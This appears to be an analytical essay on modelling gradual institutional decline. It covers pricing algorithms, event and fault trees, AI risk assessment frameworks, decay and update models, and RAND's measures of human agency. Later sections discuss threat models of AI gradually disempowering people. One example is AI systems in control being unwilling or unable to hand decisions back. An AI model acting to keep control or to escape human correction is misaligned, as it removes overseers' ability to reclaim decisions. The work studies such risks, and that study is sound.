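Pricing algorithms are a hard case for the argument that general law is enough. The Sherman Act is very general, and courts have applied it to new industries for more than a century. But courts can adapt a rule to new facts only if somebody has done what the rule prohibits. When two programs reach high prices separately, buyers lose money but nobody has broken Section 1. Evidence of the effects can also take years to arrive. German gas stations began using the software widely in 2017, and the study of its effects appeared in final form in 2024.

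The case for restraint is stronger for the details of a new law. After the first GPT-4 experiments, a legislature might have regulated the wording of instructions to pricing agents. Two years later, Keppo and colleagues found that differences in goals and data could matter a lot, which suggests limiting data sharing instead. California avoided tying its law to one kind of software by covering any shared pricing method that uses competitors' data. Such a broad definition should age well, but it would burden harmless tools if the law did not also require an agreement or coercion for a violation.

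### When a changed effect is a harm

Drift is not always harmful, because a rule's earlier effect was not necessarily good. When Tennessee's districts stopped overweighting rural votes, rural voters lost influence, but few people would say this harmed democracy. To show harm, an analyst has to say who is worse off, compared with what, and by which standard.

For competition law, a reasonable standard is whether buyers pay more, or get less, than they would if sellers with the same technology and costs competed. This can give a different answer from a comparison with the past. Suppose a product sells for $10, and new software cuts sellers' costs enough that competition would lower the price to $9. If the sellers' programs hold the price at $9.60, the standard counts this as a harm because buyers pay 60 cents more than they would under competition, even though they pay 40 cents less than before.

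By that standard, the simulations with GPT-5.2 show harm, but only to simulated buyers. The German evidence is more serious, because a station that earns a higher margin on the same fuel is charging drivers more for it. Fish and colleagues also cite research by Adams and others showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence, because a markup can also grow when a firm's costs fall.

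The verdict can depend on the standard used, even when the facts are clear. Some economists count only losses to society as a whole, so they don't count money that moves from drivers to station owners. On their view, the harm is limited to the trips people no longer make because petrol costs more, and it is probably small. Competition authorities usually give more weight to what buyers pay.

The share of people with health insurance through a job is a poor measure of harm by itself. It would also fall if employers dropped their plans because a government had introduced public insurance, and that need not leave anyone worse off. Hacker's question about who bears the risk is more useful here. A contractor who earns enough to buy insurance has lost a benefit but still shares the risk with others, whereas a former employee who cannot afford insurance has to pay for an illness alone.

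## Representing gradual change in an event-based risk model

After choosing a standard of harm, an analyst estimates how likely the harm is. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft do this with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initiating event and its frequency, then branches according to what could happen next, with a probability for each branch.

Suppose the inlet valve of a chemical tank sticks open once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. A backup valve then fails to close in 5% of cases. If it fails, an alarm sounds, but in 10% of those cases nobody stops the pump in time.

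| What happens after the valve sticks | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The backup valve closes | 0.2 × 0.95 | 0.19 |
| The backup fails, but somebody stops the pump | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.009 |
| The backup fails and the tank overflows | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.001 |

The tank should therefore overflow about once in a thousand years.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. If a backup valve fails when it is jammed (2%) or when the power is out (3%), and these causes are independent, it fails with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5%. If it failed only when both happened, the probability would be 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%.

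Working backward can also expose a mistake in the event tree. Suppose a power cut also silences the alarm, so nobody stops the pump. The frequency of an overflow is then 0.2 × (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.1), or 0.0064 a year. That is about once in 160 years rather than once in a thousand, although each part is as reliable as before. The probability on each branch has to account for what has already happened.

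### What each kind of change adds to the tree

Displacement, layering and conversion all involve acts, which fit easily into an event tree. In an invented case of conversion, a country appoints a new head of its labour inspectorate every four years, or 0.25 times a year. There is a 20% chance that the new head redirects the inspectorate from punishing employers to advising them, and a 50% chance that the courts allow it. The expected frequency of conversion is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025 a year, or once in 40 years.

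Layering usually needs more branches, because the added rule is rarely harmful by itself. For school vouchers, the tree would have to include whether the legislature adopts them, how it funds them, and how many pupils leave public schools.

An analyst can represent drift as a missing update or as the crossing of a threshold. "Congress does not raise the minimum wage in the next ten years" and "the minimum wage falls below half its 2009 purchasing power" can each have a probability, like any other branch. The second would happen in about 2036 if prices kept rising at their average rate since 2009 and Congress did nothing. Neither event has to be a decision, although a missing update may hide several decisions, such as the six failed votes to end debate on the 1978 labour bill.

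| Mode | What the analyst can enter as an event | What the event leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Legislators replace a rule | People leaving the old rule for a competing one |
| Layering | Somebody adds a rule | How many people come to use it |
| Conversion | A court or agency adopts a new reading | How widely officials follow it |
| Drift | Nobody updates the rule by a certain date, or its effect falls below a threshold | How far and how fast the effect declines |

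Unlike a valve sticking, a threshold crossing also need not involve anything unusual on the day it happens. A worker whose wage falls from 51% to 49% of its former value will hardly notice, unless something else depends on the 50% threshold.

### A risk assessment framework for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted these engineering methods to general-purpose AI. Assessors begin with what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how these could lead to harm. They can also start from a harm and work backward. Each link in the chain is a "discrete transformation", such as a change in a system's state, the use of a capability or the crossing of a critical threshold. The probability of a simple scenario is

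P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If these were 50%, 10% and 20%, for example, the result would be 1%.

Because many of the events have never happened, assessors choose a likelihood band rather than estimating an exact probability. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. A separate scale has six levels of severity.

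The framework includes gradual harm in two ways. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish direct pathways, such as a hacked computer system, from systemic ones, such as AI-generated misinformation eroding trust in institutions. They also list "propagation operators", which describe how a risk spreads or grows from one step to the next. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. Small harms add up (accrual), other healthcare providers adopt similar models (correlation), and medical practice adapts to rely on them (entrainment). Assessors can report the scenario under one or more of six societal risks, including "governance breakdown".

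Gradual change can therefore appear in the description of a link, but the assessor still has to turn it into a likelihood within a fixed period. The length of that period matters a great deal when drift is slow. If a rule's effect shrinks by 3% a year, it halves in about 23 years. Unless someone updates the rule, the chance of losing half its effect is zero in a ten-year assessment and 100% in a 25-year one.

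The framework's summary of its results may also hide accumulation. For each group of system characteristics, the report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario, so a very dangerous scenario isn't averaged away. But if an AI system slightly weakened twenty public bodies, the report card would show only the risk level of the worst single case. Assessors can see all the scenarios in a separate matrix, but they would have to judge the combined effect themselves.

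Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates become especially subjective when assessors consider how harm spreads through society. For future work, they propose network models, which could represent feedback loops. When they released the framework, its accompanying spreadsheet tool was still in initial user testing, and they had not yet published their planned case studies. The framework gives assessors a place to record institutional decline, but there is little evidence yet of how well they can estimate it.

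*Sociopolitical Risks of AI* argues that existing frameworks miss harms from the combined use of AI rather than from any single failure. In its example, an agency cannot process the million coherent submissions it receives, all of which comply with the AI provider's policies. An analyst looking for an initiating event would find only permitted actions.

One could use a threshold instead. Suppose an agency can read 50,000 comments a year and now receives 20,000, and the number grows by 20% a year. The agency will run out of capacity in the sixth year. But the harm may start earlier, when officials begin to skim, and the agency could hire more staff before then.

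### Decisive and accumulative risk

Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk concerns a single large event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI could abruptly cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

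Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. False content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals can attack power grids through networks of household devices. Surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The story shows how these problems could reinforce one another, so that none needs to destroy civilisation by itself, but it gives no evidence of how likely this is.

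Accumulative risk still fits an event tree fairly well, because it ends with a triggering event. Suppose a major attack on the power grid happens 0.05 times a year. If society is resilient, the chance that an attack leads to collapse is 1%, which gives 0.0005 collapses a year. If years of smaller disruptions raise that chance to 20%, the rate rises twentyfold to 0.01 a year, even though attacks are no more frequent. The analyst can keep the same tree but has to keep revising the probability on one branch, for reasons that the tree doesn't represent.

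Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into an event-based model because it needs no trigger or collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the level of human agency at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that people permanently lose meaningful agency. A society with little agency now could still have a good chance of regaining it, and one with a lot could have a high chance of losing it permanently. An event tree is suited to estimating the probability of permanent loss, but someone first has to specify how the level of agency changes over time.

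### A model of decay and update

The following invented model illustrates how that might work for a single rule. Its numbers are not estimates for any real institution.

Suppose that an update restores a rule's effect to 100%, and that the effect then shrinks at rate g until the next update. After a years without an update, the effect is

E = e^(−g × a)

If g is 0.03, the effect falls by about 3% of its current value each year. Updates arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. If λ is 0.1, there is one update every ten years on average, and the chance of an update next month is the same however long ago the last one was.

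Let m be the long-run average effect. Decay removes g × m a year on average. An update adds back whatever is missing, which is 1 − m on average, so updates add λ × (1 − m) a year. In the long run, gains and losses must balance:

g × m = λ × (1 − m)

m = λ / (λ + g)

An analyst may also want to know how often the effect is below some share θ, such as half. It takes ln(1/θ) / g years to fall that far. The effect is therefore below θ whenever nobody has updated the rule for at least that long. Since the chance of no update in the past a years is e^(−λ × a), the chance of finding the effect below θ is

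e^(−λ × ln(1/θ) / g) = θ^(λ/g)

With one update every ten years on average, the results are:

| Rate of decay (g) | Average effect | Chance of finding the effect below half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 77% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 79% |

The results depend only on the ratio of λ to g. If the effect decays ten times as fast, legislators have to update the rule ten times as often to get the same results, which here means once a year. A legislature that used to keep its laws reasonably up to date could therefore fall far behind even if it works as fast as before and nobody blocks an update.

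Updates may also be incomplete, as when Japan's Diet added urban seats without removing any rural ones. If each update closes only half the gap, λ × (1 − m) becomes 0.5 × λ × (1 − m), and the average effect with slow decay falls from 77% to about 63%.

The federal minimum wage is a useful check on the assumption that updates arrive at random. It has increased 22 times since 1938, which gives a λ of about 0.25 a year. At that rate, there would be only about a 1% chance that the last increase was more than 17 years ago, as it is now. Bunching partly explains the long gap, since a single law can schedule several increases. But Congress may also have become less likely to pass such a law, in which case a λ calculated from the whole period is too high for today.

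### When drift changes the chance of an update

The model's largest weakness is its assumption that λ does not depend on how far the effect has fallen. Drift can mobilise the people it harms, as Galvin and Hacker found, and so make an update more likely. It can also weaken them, as it did Tennessee's city voters.

Suppose the effect decays at the fast rate, 0.3, and people start campaigning when it falls below half, which raises the rate of updates from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. The effect takes 2.3 years to fall to half, and there is a 79% chance that no update comes in that time. Between updates, the rule's effect is above half for an average of 2.06 years and below half for an average of 0.79 / 0.5 = 1.59 years. It is therefore below half about 43% of the time, compared with 79% if the update rate stayed at 0.1.

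Now suppose instead that the rule protects the very people who would demand an update, so that λ shrinks with the effect:

λ = 0.1 × E = 0.1 × e^(−g × a)

The chance of an update gets smaller every year. Added up over the whole future, the expected number of chances is 0.1 / g, which is a finite number. The probability that no update ever comes is therefore

e^(−0.1/g)

For g = 0.3, this probability is 72%. For g = 0.03, it is about 4%, but the same risk returns after every update. The rule will therefore eventually lose its effect for good, though probably only after centuries. With a constant λ, an update always comes eventually, but here people can permanently lose the protection without anyone deciding to abolish it and without any date on which recovery becomes impossible.

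This second version is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not be able to regain influence from AI. AI systems in control would have to hand control back, people might no longer have the skills to make the decisions, and removing AI from many connected procedures would be expensive. Each of these would make a successful update less likely as people came to depend more on AI.

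MIT summarises a model of a similar process in public knowledge. In the model, a community's stock of general knowledge lasts only if people keep making an effort to learn, and accurate AI gives them less reason to. This dependence on human effort creates a tipping point. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. Like the calculations above, the model shows that such a process is possible, but not that one is under way.

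Real institutions could behave in both ways at different times. A moderate loss might provoke a campaign, while a severe one might leave nobody able to run one. An analyst who estimated λ from the campaigning period would then be too optimistic about what comes later.

### Disputed thresholds and connected institutions

The choice of θ can change the result as much as the facts do. With slow decay and a constant λ, the chance of finding the effect below 70% is 30%, and the chance of finding it below 30% is 2%. Two people who agree on every observation could therefore report very different risks if one considers democracy impaired at 70% and the other only at 30%.

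Kasirzadeh suggests that precedents, expert opinion and continued monitoring could help set critical thresholds, but says that determining the thresholds' values is outside the scope of her paper. The 100% mark in the model also depends on the choice of baseline.

Institutions also affect one another. Suppose that courts and the press each have a 10% chance of becoming less than half as effective as they once were. If they decline independently, the chance that both fall below half is 1%. If the same blocked legislature has to update the rules for both, the chance could be close to 10%, just as one power cut disabled both the backup valve and the alarm. The danger is greatest if each institution was meant to make up for the failure of the other.

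Wisakanto and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for dependencies like this, which are diagrams where the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. But a standard network does not allow loops, so it cannot directly show weaker courts harming the press while a weaker press harms the courts. To show this, the analyst would need to include a separate copy of each institution for every year. The analyst could instead use a continuous-state risk model, which tracks the strength of each institution over time.

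### Progress in AI is not a measure of decay

The speed at which AI systems improve is a poor guide to g, even though test results are easier to find than evidence of institutional effects. A system that can do a task has no effect on an institution until people use it there, and the size of the effect then depends on the task, the rule and the safeguards.

In the examples so far, capability and institutional change are only loosely connected. Fairly simple pricing software was enough to raise margins at German petrol stations, while American employers' health cover barely changed between 2023 and 2024, even though AI improved. A better model can hardly make public comments much cheaper to write, though it might make generated ones harder to detect.

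A doubling of AI capability could therefore leave g unchanged or raise it by a little or a lot. It might also raise λ, if AI helped officials find outdated laws and draft amendments. To estimate g, a researcher has to measure the effect of a particular rule at several dates between updates. For example, if the effect fell from 100% to 80% in five years, g would be ln(1/0.8) / 5, or about 0.045.

Even a good estimate may not hold for long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or a strict new law could interrupt it. In the model, g would then change over time, perhaps falling to zero for some rules. An interruption would not restore what people had already lost, but it would give legislators more time to act.

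### RAND's measures of human agency

When the threatened harm is a loss of influence, the effect to measure is who can decide what. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes ways to measure this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member.

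They propose three measures:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed
- how large the minimal coalitions are
- who belongs to the minimal coalitions

A committee of five that decides by majority shows why the membership matters. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. Now suppose that AI systems take over some of the seats:

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
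|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The majority voting rule and the number and size of the coalitions never change, but once AI systems hold three seats, people can no longer decide anything without them. The first seat alone removes six of the ten coalitions in which people could decide without AI systems, so an analyst who waited for the third seat would miss most of the decline.

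Moon and Boudreaux call this process AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence through disenfranchisement, when fewer of them take part in decisions, and through agenda control, when AI determines which options they see. Agenda control is the easiest to overlook. If five people vote on three options that an AI system has selected from twenty, counting the votes will still show ten all-human coalitions. Yet the people cannot adopt any of the other seventeen options without the system's cooperation. The analyst therefore has to treat the selection of options as part of the decision.

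The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far an institution is from this state. An institution ruled by a human dictator would also be in it, so this distance measures how concentrated power is. Determining whether people have lost power to AI requires knowing who is in the coalition.

They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military decisions. They also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people if necessary. Such a test would provide some evidence about λ, which past legislation cannot provide for a situation that has never arisen.

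These measures are hard to apply outside a committee with clear voting rules. A minister may be formally free to reject an AI system's advice but have neither the time nor the staff to check it, so the system in practice makes decisions that are formally the minister's alone. Boudreaux therefore suggests tracking more practical signs over time: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models could affect human decision-making.

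Data on individual users would not be enough to show gradual institutional change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models. It treats the disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive. An official might use AI sensibly in every conversation while their ministry gradually stopped employing people who could do the work without it.

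A falling override rate can also be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system gives bad advice in 10% of cases and officials reject all of it, so they override the system 10% of the time. If the rate falls to 5%, the system may be making half as many mistakes, or the officials may be missing half of them. An agency could find out which by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to a test set and recording how many its staff catch. If they caught 95% one year and 60% three years later, they would have become worse at checking the system, even if the system had improved.
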